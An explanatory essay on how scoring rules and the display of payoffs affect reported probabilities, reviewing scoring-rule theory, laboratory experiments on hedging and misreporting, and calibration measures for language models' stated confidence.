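# How instructions about scoring distort reported probabilities, in people and in language models

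## Reported probabilities, scoring rules and the penalty for a wrong answer

Probability elicitation means asking how likely something is and recording the answer as a number. Meteorologists were proposing percentages for rain forecasts by 1920. Economists ask laboratory subjects for probabilities to find out what the subjects expect, and websites such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus collect them from volunteers. More recently, engineers have begun asking language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually with the question "how confident are you that your answer is correct?"

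Reported probabilities are normally scored once the outcome is known, and the scoring can influence which probabilities are reported. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, the US meteorologist Brier (1950) warned that a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a scoring scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way, and proposed one that is still in use.

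### The report and the belief behind it

The report, r, is the probability that a person or model states. The underlying belief, p, is the probability that the person or model would act on if nothing about the question biased the answer. These symbols follow *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, a survey of elicitation methods by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014).

An outsider sees r and never p. Laboratory economists get round this by supplying the probability themselves. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, showed participants two urns, told them the chance that a random selection would pick the red one, and then asked them for that chance. If the screen says eight in ten and the participant reports 65%, fifteen points went missing somewhere between reading and reporting. (The experimenters checked whether participants had simply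 misunderstood the task, and concluded that they had not: people who saw no figures about the payment gave the stated odds back at high rates.)

Nobody can supply p for a language model judging its own answer, so researchers use stand-ins. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with two of them in five small Qwen2.5 models. One was the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. The other came from a simple classifier that predicted this agreement from the model's internal activations. Stated confidence had almost no correlation with either (0.086, pooled). "Belief" is therefore less clearly defined for a model than for a person looking at an urn, because there are several candidates for p and the stated number may track none of them.

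### Calibration and the ways of missing it

Suppose rain falls on eight of ten cloudy mornings and two of ten clear ones, and four forecasters give a probability of rain every morning.

| Forecaster | Report on cloudy mornings (rain on 8 of 10) | Report on clear mornings (rain on 2 of 10) | Expected calibration error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Ben | 65% | 35% | 0.15 | 0.1825 |
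| Cora | 95% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.1825 |
| Dev | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Ada is calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. Ben's reports show compression, meaning that they are closer to a default, here 50%, than the actual chances are. One possible cause is hedging, which is softening a report on purpose to limit the loss if it proves wrong. But Ben may also have misread the scale or left a slider near its starting point, and we can't tell from the table which explanation is right. Cora is overconfident. Every morning she gives 95% to one of the two outcomes, but she is right only 80% of the time.

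The fourth column holds the measure that most work on language models uses. To compute the expected calibration error, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sort the reports into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average report and the share that came true, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | share true in bin b − average report in bin b |

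Here n_b is the number of reports in bin b and N is the total number of reports. When a model judges its own answers, "true" means the answer was correct.

A forecaster who gives the overall average chance of rain every day has a calibration error of zero, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell rainy days from dry ones. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show that the forecasts are useful. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model that answers questions about images. On clean pictures, the model was right 99% of the time and its stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%, so its calibration error looked fine. The study also computed AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Stated confidence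 scored 0.49, about the same as flipping a coin (0.5), while a confidence signal from inside the same model scored 0.92.

Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this on 842 questions. After recalibration, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.068 for agreement among sampled answers, but agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Calibration error also depends on the number of bins used to calculate it. Using ten bins instead of fifteen lowered the internal classifier's error from 0.050 to 0.034 on the same data.

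Mean squared error, in the last column, correctly ranks Dev last. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, an elementary introduction to scoring, splits this error into three parts. Uncertainty comes from the events themselves (0.25 when it rains half the time), resolution is subtracted for telling the events apart, and reliability is added for miscalibration. Ada's error is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0, Ben's and Cora's are each 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.0225, and Dev's is 0.25, with nothing subtracted. An instruction that moves every report toward the average can lower the calibration error while making the reports useless. *CALIBER*, a 2026 study of model confidence before and after reasoning, reports all three measures side by side for this reason.

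### Quadratic and logarithmic scoring

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a report and the actual outcome into a score or a payment. The quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, subtracts the squared error from 1:

score = 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens, and 1 − r² if it does not.

Brier's own version added up the squared errors over every possible outcome, so it ran from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst. Reversing or stretching the scale doesn't affect anything that follows. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln r if the event happens and ln(1 − r) if it doesn't.

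Both rules are proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a proper rule as one under which no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's own belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. For the quadratic rule the proof takes two lines. A forecaster with belief p who reports r expects

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

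= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and negative otherwise. An honest report is therefore the only one that maximizes the expected score, whatever p is.

The proof assumes that the forecaster wants only to maximize their expected score. A risk-averse person paid in money does better by reporting a probability closer to 50% than the one they believe, so economists devised the binarized scoring rule, in which the score determines the chance of winning a fixed prize. MacKay notes that a bonus has to be proportional to the score, because a bonus for passing a threshold makes a proper rule improper.

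A forecaster who calls an event impossible loses one point under the quadratic rule if it happens, and an infinite number under the logarithmic rule. Experimenters cannot collect an infinite debt, so they truncate the logarithmic rule, but Schlag and colleagues point out that it is then no longer strictly proper. With three or more outcomes, the quadratic rule can give a better score to a forecaster who put less probability on the actual result, because the score also depends on how the remaining probability was spread. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a football match, and a forecaster who gave a Brazil win, draw and loss 50%, 30% and 20% outscores one who gave them 55%, 45% and 0%. This cannot happen with only two outcomes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open scores its forecasters with the Brier (quadratic) rule and Metaculus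 uses the logarithmic one.

### What a misreport costs

In this example, a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.8. The last column shows a linear rule, discussed below, which gives a score of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not.

| Report | Quadratic score if it happens | Quadratic score if it does not | Expected quadratic score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
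| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 expects a score of 0.84 from reporting honestly, 0.83 from reporting 0.7, and 0.80 from reporting 0.6. The expected loss is (r − p)², where r is the report and p is the belief, so misreporting by 0.1 lowers the expected score by only 0.01, and misreporting by 0.05 lowers it by a quarter of that. In the experiments by Danz and colleagues, the score was a percentage chance of winning $8, so misreporting by 0.1 cost eight cents on average. In return, moving the report from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the score from 0.36 to 0.51 if the event doesn't happen. The trade looks better still near certainty. Someone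 who believes 0.99 and reports 0.89 raises that score about tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.21, and loses only about 0.01 if the event happens.

Flatness also makes the distortion hard to see in the scores. Suppose an analyst scores honest reports of 0.8 and shaded reports of 0.7 on the same events. The average difference is 0.01 per event, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the difference takes roughly 250 events to reach two standard errors. A team that watches only its average score could fail to notice ten points of compression for a long time.

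Among proper rules whose scores stay between 0 and 1, any rule that is steeper than the quadratic rule at some beliefs must be flatter at others. Healy's lecture slides in *ExpEcon Methods* explain that the total curvature of such a rule is limited, and the quadratic rule spreads the maximum evenly over beliefs from 0 to 1. The logarithmic rule avoids this limit because its scores have no lower bound. Under it, reporting ten points too low reduces the expected score by about 0.026 at a belief of 0.8 and about 0.081 at a belief of 0.99, so the penalty for shading is largest when the forecaster is nearly sure. The choice of rule can also affect the belief itself. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) studies an expert who can pay for extra flips of a coin before reporting its bias, and shows that some proper rules reward the extra precision more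 than others do.

### The linear rule

Paying people in proportion to the probability they gave to what happened encourages them to exaggerate. Under this linear rule, a forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports r has an expected score of (1 − p) + r(2p − 1), a straight line in r. The line slopes upward for any belief above 0.5, so the best report is 1. A forecaster with belief 0.8 expects 0.68 for reporting it truthfully and 0.80 for claiming certainty.

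Improper scoring rules, such as the linear rule, distort the probabilities people report, but the effect may not be immediate. Schotter and Trevino (2013) describe two experiments in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*. In 1989, Nelson and Bessler selected only risk-neutral subjects, showed them a series of numbers and asked them to spread probabilities over eight ranges for the next value. They paid some subjects by the linear rule and others by the quadratic rule. The two groups gave similar reports for the first fifteen rounds and diverged only later, which suggests that people first have to learn which reports earn the most. In 2009, Palfrey and Wang asked observers to predict the moves of players in a game, and the observers paid by the linear rule gave the most extreme forecasts.

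### When to answer and when to abstain

Many tests never ask for a probability. They let the respondent answer or abstain, for instance by saying "I don't know". Score a right answer +1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0. A respondent who is right with probability p expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, which is at least zero when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

If a right answer earns one point and no answer earns zero, a respondent who faces a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer should answer when at least 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) sets the threshold at confidence t. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and guessing never scores lower than not answering.

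This scheme reveals only whether the belief is above or below t, but it is closely related to the quadratic rule. Suppose a forecaster is offered the same question at every threshold t between 0 and 1, gaining 1 − t for a right answer and losing t for a wrong one. If a report of r means answering at every threshold below r, the payoffs add up to the quadratic rule, apart from a factor of two and a term that the report cannot affect. Gneiting and Raftery present Schervish's general result from 1989, in which the quadratic rule is the case that weights all thresholds equally. Adding up the payoffs in this way explains why the quadratic rule is flat near the true belief. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.7 chooses wrongly only at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.8, where answering is worth little more than abstaining.

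Under a single penalty, a timid respondent can lose far more points. Ghosh and colleagues let their Qwen2.5 models answer or pass, with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeded two-thirds. They had also asked the models to rate their confidence on the same questions from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 ratings were 90 or higher. The models still passed in 26.8% of those cases. If the chance of being right was really 90%, each pass gave up an expected 0.7 points. The ratings may not have expressed the models' beliefs, or the penalties may not have determined their choices, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The models are also small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so the figure is no guide to the strongest systems of 2026.

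### Where a language model meets its scoring

Participants in a laboratory experiment read the scoring rule on an instruction sheet and then receive a payment based on it. For a language model, the rule can appear in several places. One is the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of the user's messages to set the model's role and rules for the whole conversation. It may announce a penalty for wrong answers, though usually nothing is at stake. Another is a rubric, a set of written instructions for grading answers, such as "deduct a point for unsupported claims". A second language model, called a grader model, reads an answer, applies the rubric and returns a score.

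In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers with higher rewards more likely. In the common version that Wang and colleagues describe, the program compares each answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is the answer-or-abstain scheme with λ at zero, so abstaining never gets a higher reward than answering. Some newer rewards add a term for stated confidence. Unlike a scoring rule announced in a prompt, a reward changes the model whether or not any text describes it.

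Some of these influences are welcome. A payment that makes a forecaster study the clouds for longer changes the forecaster's belief, and the reported probability changes with it. But an explanation of the scoring, a slider's starting point or a line in a rubric can also change the reported probability when the evidence and the judgment haven't changed. Anyone who needs honest probabilities from people or models has to find out which parts of an elicitation do this.

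## Deciding how much to tell people about the scoring rule

Anyone who pays for forecasts under a proper scoring rule has to decide how much of the rule to explain. People can only respond to incentives they know about, but when economists at the University of Pittsburgh showed some participants exactly what each answer would pay, those participants reported less truthfully than others who saw no figures. Two economists at Ohio State University have since argued that the effect depends on the design of the screen and that hardly anyone distorts a report on purpose. The two groups disagree partly about why reports drift toward 50%, which economists thought they had already explained.

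### Risk aversion and the binarized rule

The old explanation was risk aversion. Take a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 80% and can earn up to a dollar under the quadratic rule. An honest report earns 96 cents if the event happens and 36 cents if it doesn't, while a report of 50% earns 75 cents either way. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, points out that a risk-averse person can remove the risk entirely by reporting equal probabilities. A mildly risk-averse person would go only part of the way. If the forecaster values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much, the best report r maximizes

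0.8 × √(1 − (1 − r)²) + 0.2 × √(1 − r²),

which gives r ≈ 0.74. On this account the forecaster knows the right answer and shades it for a sensible reason, so the cure is to change what the score buys.

Hossain and Okui (2009) proposed paying forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize, in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*. If the forecaster receives either, say, $8 or nothing, their expected utility is P × u($8) + (1 − P) × u($0), where P is the overall chance of winning and u is the value they put on money. A higher P is better whatever the shape of u, and under the quadratic rule P is highest when the report equals the belief. The experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1 and pays the prize if the squared error of the report is smaller than that number. A report of 80% on an event that happens has a squared error of 0.04, so it wins 96% of the time.

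In the published version, *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Hossain and Okui gave the same people both the binarized rule and the ordinary quadratic one. Reports came closer to the true probabilities under the binarized rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, gave each person only one rule and found the same advantage.

The theory assumes that people combine two kinds of uncertainty. An honest forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely has a 96% chance of the prize if it happens and a 36% chance if it doesn't, and has to combine these into an overall chance of 0.8 × 96% + 0.2 × 36% = 84%. Economists call this reducing a compound lottery. Healy describes the experimental evidence on whether people do this as "pretty negative" in general, with scoring rules as an exception.

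### The Pittsburgh experiments

Danz and colleagues asked whether the binarized rule has behavioral incentive compatibility, meaning that people who see the incentives actually report truthfully. They set two minimum requirements. Telling people about the incentives should make truthful reports more common, and most people who choose directly among the payoffs should pick the one that is best in theory.

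In each of ten rounds of the urn task, a screen showed the student the chance of red, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent, and the student was asked to report it with a slider. The student then gave two more answers, each after seeing a ball drawn from the selected urn. The experimenters paid for one answer in each of two rounds, with a prize of $8. They focused on the first answer, because the student had just seen the correct number, and counted any other number as a misreport.

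Every group read that the most accurate guess would give the largest chance of winning. Each group had about 60 people, and the groups differed in what else they learned. The figures below are percentages of initial answers.

| What participants learned about payoffs | Misreports, all priors | Prior of 50% | Other priors | Other priors: toward 50% | Other priors: toward the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
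| Full figures on screen | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 | 17.2 |
| Full figures plus a calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| Verbal description, no figures | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Assurance only | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Feedback after each round: rounds 1–2 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| Feedback after each round: rounds 9–10 | 34.2 | 25.5 | 40.6 | 8.7 | 27.5 |

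Students in the full-figures group saw two chances of winning beneath the slider, one for each urn, and both changed as they moved it. Moving it from 80% to 70% lowered one chance by 5 points and raised the other by 15. These students misreported twice as often as those who had only the assurance. Their misreports were off by 17 points on average and did not become less frequent over the ten rounds. Only 15% of the full-figures group gave the stated prior every time, compared with half of the assurance-only group. Students in the assurance-only group could ask for the payment details at the end, and one out of 60 did.

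The evidence for a pull toward the middle is much weaker within the full-figures group than in the comparison with the assurance-only group. Where the prior was not 50%, about 54% of the full-figures group's misreports lay between the prior and 50%, and 33% lay toward the nearer extreme. That difference fell just short of the usual 0.05 standard (p = 0.058). Taking the figures away, as in the assurance-only group, cut misreports toward 50% from 28.3% of answers to 5.8% (p < 0.001), while misreports toward the nearer extreme fell only from 17.2% to 10.8% (p = 0.160).

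The pull toward 50% was also stronger for priors further from 50%. When Danz and colleagues modeled each report as a weighted average of the true prior and 50%, the weight on 50% was 0.29 for priors of 20% and 80% and 0.15 for priors of 30% and 70%. With those weights, a prior of 80% becomes a report of about 71%, and a prior of 70% becomes a report of about 67%. A safety analyst who cares most about confident forecasts would therefore lose the most information in those forecasts.

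Risk aversion did not explain the misreports. Danz and colleagues measured each student's attitude to risk with a series of paid choices, and it predicted neither how often the student misreported nor in which direction. The binarized rule is meant to remove the effect of risk attitudes, but risk aversion should matter under the ordinary quadratic rule, which they also tested online with 60 people per group. Giving people the full figures again raised misreports, from 25.6% to 39.2% where the prior was not 50%, and attitudes to risk again predicted neither their frequency nor their direction.

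Another possible cause was the difficulty of working out the compound lottery. The calculator did this for the students, showing the overall chance of winning for any report once they typed in a belief. With it, misreports at priors other than 50% fell by 13 points (p = 0.056) and no longer tended toward 50%, but they were still twice as common as in the assurance-only group. Danz and colleagues conclude that about 38% of the full-figures group's misreports at these priors came from the task itself, 25% from failing to combine the lotteries, and 37% from something else about the payoffs. These shares are rough because the differences used to calculate them are uncertain. The calculator seems to have helped mainly students who did well on a short test of reflective thinking.

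Another group began with only the assurance, then learned after each round what chance of winning their answers had earned. Their misreports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two (p = 0.003), and reached the level of the full-figures group within four rounds. Misreports toward 50% rose by about 6 points and misreports toward the nearer extreme rose by 12, so the breakdown doesn't support Danz and colleagues' description of the change as growing bias toward the center. The larger rise toward the extreme may have occurred because the feedback covered only the urn the computer had selected. When the likely urn came up, as it usually did, the student learned that a more extreme report would have earned a higher chance of winning. Feedback therefore made reports less accurate, but this result is poor evidence that people were learning to hedge.

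The figures also affected answers to harder questions, in which students saw balls drawn and had to update the prior by Bayes' rule. Hardly any students got the exact answer. Where the correct answer was roughly between 15% and 35% or between 65% and 85%, the full-figures group reported exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the assurance-only group.

The most direct test of the payoffs did not ask about beliefs. Danz and colleagues had 162 people choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets that offered the same chances of winning as the binarized rule. Each pair had a red ticket and a blue one, and the red ticket had a 20% or 30% chance of being the one that counted. At 20%, 50.6% of participants chose a pair that was more evenly balanced than the best one, and 19.8% chose a more lopsided pair. At 30%, the shares were 38.3% and 18.5%. Nobody told participants which choice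 was best, so some may have failed to work it out, but they could not have misunderstood a question about probability because they were not asked one.

### A different conclusion about confidence

A researcher who uses reported beliefs to explain something else can draw the wrong conclusion from compressed reports. To show how, Danz and colleagues repeated a 2007 experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, which had found that men enter competitions more often than women who perform equally well, partly because men are more confident of winning.

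In the new version, 142 students added two-digit numbers, first for 50 cents a sum and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 a sum. They then chose one of these schemes for another round. At the end, they stated their chances of having come first, second, third and fourth in the tournament, under the binarized rule with a $4 prize. Of the 142 students, 68 saw the payoff figures and 74 did not.

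Without the figures, women rated their chance of coming first 15 points lower than men with the same performance (p = 0.005). With the figures, the gap was 4 points (p = 0.523). Accounting for confidence reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15 without the figures, but with them the gap went from 36 points to 38. A researcher who had run only the version with full figures would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident and that confidence had nothing to do with the gap in entry.

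Compression can produce this pattern because the men's beliefs were further from an even split, so it would move their answers more. If a share α of people give the default answer instead of their belief, the measured gap in confidence shrinks to (1 − α) times its true size. The compressed answers are then a poor measure of confidence, so some of the effect of confidence appears in a statistical analysis as an effect of gender.

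The samples are small, though. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 8 points, based on the published standard errors, so chance could account for it. The urn experiments are better evidence that payoff figures change what people report. The competition study adds an example of the damage. The risk is common, since researchers gave participants payoff figures in about 70% of the binarized-rule papers that Danz and colleagues reviewed.

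### The reply from Ohio State

A wrong answer to an easy question is hard to interpret, because someone who is told that the chance is 80% and then asked to state it may suspect a trick. To find out what people intended, Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, read the messages that students exchanged while answering in pairs. Their results come from presentation slides, which they have updated as more data arrived.

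In the study, 307 participants answered eleven questions alone and again in pairs, with both members of a pair entering the same number. They all read the same statement about how to earn the most. One group used the binarized rule, one saw no payoff figures, and one used a multiple price list.

A price list has 100 rows, and on each one the participant chooses between $8 if the event happens and a stated chance of $8, which rises from 1% on the first row to 100% on the last. Someone who believes the event has a probability of 60% should take the bet on the event up to row 60 and the stated chance after that. The switching point is the reported probability. One row, picked at random, determines the payment, so a false switching point gives the participant the worse option on some rows and a better one on none. Healy and Kagel prove that the list rewards truthful reports under weaker assumptions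 than the binarized rule does, because participants don't have to reduce a compound lottery. But a misreport lowers the expected payment by only half as much as it does under the binarized rule.

The pairs' error rates on the seven questions with a correct answer were as follows, in percent.

| Question | Binarized rule | Price list | No figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of red from a jar with 12 red marbles out of 20 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
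| Chance of heads on a coin | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Median of a three-slice spinner | 13.8 | 25.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean of a three-slice spinner | 45.7 | 28.2 | 17.9 |
| Median of a six-slice spinner | 32.8 | 58.6 | 47.2 |
| Updating after one marble | 59.5 | 54.1 | 73.1 |
| Updating after two marbles | 94.7 | 93.5 | 100.0 |

On the jar question, people working alone did almost as well as pairs, with 97% right under the binarized rule and 92% right both under the price list and without figures. Misreports were several times as common in Pittsburgh. Pairs without figures did worst on the two updating questions, and Healy suggests that payoff details distract people from easy questions but may help them concentrate on hard ones. The evidence for this is weak, because only about 30 pairs worked without figures, and they did best by a wide margin on the mean of the spinner, which was not an easy question.

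Two people independently coded the chats for signs of manipulation. Of the 61 pairs under the binarized rule, 16 used the on-screen calculator to compare payoffs, 8 departed from a belief they had stated, and 6 did both. Healy's lecture notes from March 2026 give lower counts for this rule, with 10 pairs comparing payoffs and 1 departing from its belief. Of the 61 pairs using the price list, 3 compared payoffs and 3 departed from a stated belief. Coders found neither behavior among pairs without figures. Pairs mostly did these things on questions they did not know the answer to. On easy questions, only 1 of 244 answers under the binarized rule departed from a stated belief.

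The messages show plenty of confusion. One pair compromised on 55% for a coin toss because one of them insisted that heads was more likely. Another pair, estimating how many people could name Australia's capital, started at 90% and moved to 100% because the calculator displayed a higher number for 100%. The pair was certainly trying to exploit the payoffs, but this made their report more extreme.

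Healy and Kagel then tried the linear rule, under which lying can raise the chance of winning. Someone who believes red has a 60% chance can expect to win 52% of the time by reporting 60%, and 60% of the time by reporting 100%. The screen was the same kind as for the binarized rule and gave no advice about the best answer. Even so, 90% of people working alone and all 30 pairs gave the true figure for the jar. Of the six individuals who didn't, only two chose 100%. Healy and Kagel conclude that people respond weakly to incentives and seem to dislike lying.

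This result weakens the case that people in experiments routinely calculate which misreport pays best. Honest answers also don't prove that a scoring rule is good, since people gave them under a bad one. The participants may not have had time to learn which reports paid best. Healy and Kagel's participants saw only a few questions of each type, and in Nelson and Bessler's 1989 experiment, the linear and quadratic rules produced different reports only in the later rounds.

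### Why a different formula won't help

Danz and colleagues suggest that the payoffs tempt people because a small loss in the likely case buys a large gain in the unlikely one. Healy and Kagel answer that every proper scoring rule has this feature. Write s₁(r) for the payoff from report r if the event happens and s₀(r) for the payoff if it doesn't. An honest report can be the best one only if a small change in it leaves the expected payoff unchanged:

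p × s₁′(p) + (1 − p) × s₀′(p) = 0,

so −s₀′(p) / s₁′(p) = p / (1 − p).

Under any smooth proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and reports slightly less gains four times as much if the event doesn't happen as they lose if it does. At 99%, the gain is 99 times the loss. The loss is correspondingly more likely than the gain, so shading the report toward 50% never helps on average, but it will look tempting to anyone who compares the two payoffs without weighting them by their probabilities.

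The argument is correct, so there is no point in searching for a proper rule without the asymmetry. But people may still react to the asymmetry when they see it, and an experimenter can decide how prominently to display it. A price list hides it by asking for a series of simple choices.

The Ohio State evidence has a gap because the two easy questions about probability had answers of 60% and 50%, where the same ratio is only 1.5 and 1. If the asymmetry causes hedging, we would expect little of it at those answers. Most of the compression in Pittsburgh appeared at priors of 20%, 30%, 70% and 80%. Healy and Kagel also halved the binarized payoffs to match the price list, which halved the gain from shading that participants could see.

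### Deliberate hedging or confusion

Healy and Kagel offer several reasons why the Pittsburgh students misreported so often. The students answered by clicking on a slider, which makes it harder to give an exact answer than typing does. The screen also showed the true probability in small type, next to payoff figures that kept changing. The slider can't be the whole explanation, because the assurance-only group used the same one and misreported half as often. The changing payoff figures are a more plausible cause, and they fit the Pittsburgh finding that more information led to more misreporting.

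Healy and Kagel tested their ideas online with five groups of about 100 US adults. Two groups saw payoff details on the answer screen, one under the binarized rule and the other under the price list. Two more read about the same rules only in the instructions, and the fifth saw no figures. Healy and Kagel conclude that the Pittsburgh result is sensitive to the interface. They call their study a "robust replication" and ask readers not to say that the original failed to replicate, since they also changed the participants, the payoffs, the illustrations and the way people entered their answers. Because these changes were made together, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

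Other work suggests that the Pittsburgh error rates are not unusual. Danz and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Holt and Smith, also with two urns, in which 20% to 33% of people misreported a known prior of 50%, depending on the method. The Pittsburgh rates for that prior were 20% to 26%. Nobody can hedge toward the middle at 50%, so errors there must come from inattention, distrust or misunderstanding.

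Hedging and confusion are also not as distinct as they seem in the dispute. After the Pittsburgh experiment, one student wrote that keeping the payoffs at 75% each was the way to make the most money. That student reported 50% deliberately but was wrong about the payoff, because with a prior of 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time. Another student wrote of being risk-averse and staying near 50% because it paid 75% whichever urn came up, which sounds more like a real preference for safety. The calculator should have corrected the first student but not the second. It removed only some of the misreports, and a mixture of motives fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

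The chats may also undercount hedging, because people who have to propose a false number to a stranger in writing have a reason to give the true one. Healy and Kagel found that working in pairs reduced misreports under the linear rule. For someone who needs honest probabilities, though, why people misreport matters less than what prompts them to do it, which in Pittsburgh was detailed payoff information.

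### Paying a flat fee

If payoff details cause trouble, an experimenter might pay everyone the same amount instead of using a scoring rule. The evidence on whether this lowers the quality of the reports is mixed. Healy lists a 2004 study by Offerman and Sonnemans that found no difference between a flat fee and the quadratic rule, and a 2013 study by Armantier and Treich that found reports varied more without incentives.

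Researchers have also tested this online, where participants may give a survey only a few minutes of attention. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon compared a flat fee with the binarized rule and with a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, in which a random draw decides whether the participant gets a bet on the event or a lottery with known odds. With Banko-Ferran, they later ran a similar comparison, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, in which the experimenters supplied the probabilities and so knew the right answers. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the complicated methods, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than simply asking.

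A flat fee can also compress reported probabilities. Healy and Kagel describe unpaid elicitation as noisier and more prone to default answers such as 50%. A person who doesn't bother to think and a person who is hedging against a bad score may both answer 50%, and the analyst can't tell them apart. Many answers of 50% are therefore a reason to check both whether the incentive was too weak and whether people knew too much about it.

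Researchers can hide the formula and still pay participants. The assurance-only group in Pittsburgh could win $8 and knew that accuracy would help, but could not see what each answer would earn.

### Choosing what to show

The main argument for showing people every payoff is openness. Savage, whose 1971 paper developed much of the theory of scoring rules, wanted experimenters to present the rule through "some vivid tabular or graphic device" so that people would understand it. Experimental economists have usually followed that advice, and Danz and colleagues admit that withholding the information conflicts with the field's principles. A full table may also help people concentrate on hard questions, if Healy's interpretation of the updating results is right. But in the only large, direct comparison that used known probabilities away from 50%, showing the payoffs more than doubled misreports,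 even though the group that saw them had also read the assurance that truthful reporting pays. Someone who must publish the table can at least add a calculator that combines the two payoffs.

Explaining the rule in the instructions and leaving it off the answer screen is the best-supported compromise. The Pittsburgh group that read a short verbal description misreported 24.5% of the time, well below the full-figures group (p = 0.004) and not measurably above the assurance-only group (p = 0.610). They read that the computer would draw two random numbers, and that they would win if the event happened and their report was above the smaller number, or if it didn't happen and their report was below the larger one. The odds are the same as under the binarized rule, and a mathematically inclined reader could work them out, but the description put no tempting pair of percentages on the screen.

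Healy takes the opposite side of the dispute but gives nearly the same advice. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy recommends a price list explained in the opening instructions or an optional pop-up window, with a box where participants type the number. In the online study, 95% of people who read about the binarized rule only in the instructions passed a comprehension test, compared with 86% of those who also saw the details while answering.

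A bare assurance that accurate answers pay best is the shortest option and produced the fewest misreports in Pittsburgh. It suits quick surveys and easy questions. It also depends on trust, so it has to be true. It would be false under the linear rule, and for a risk-averse person it would also be false under a proper rule paid in money. Offering the details on request lets people check the claim and probably adds little work, since only one person in 60 asked. The assurance may work less well for hard questions, where Healy and Kagel's pairs without figures made the most updating errors, though the sample was small.

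Some projects don't need an exact probability. If a decision depends only on whether a belief exceeds 30%, Danz and colleagues suggest asking just that, because the payoffs can then be simpler and a wrong answer can cost the participant more. Another simple method is to ask for the most likely outcome and pay a prize if it occurs. Neither method shows participants a sliding scale of payoffs they could use to hedge, but both give the analyst less precise information than a probability would.

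Later feedback can undo the effect of whatever explanation people read at the start. Within four rounds, the Pittsburgh students who saw their chances of winning after each round were misreporting as often as the full-figures group. Forecasters in a contest that posts individual scores every week would learn the payoffs in much the same way, even if they read little about them on the welcome page. An organizer can withhold the scores until the end, but then forecasters can't learn from their mistakes during the contest. In a long contest, that lost learning may hurt accuracy more than reducing misreporting helps it.

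## Designing the answer form: categories, starting values and input fields

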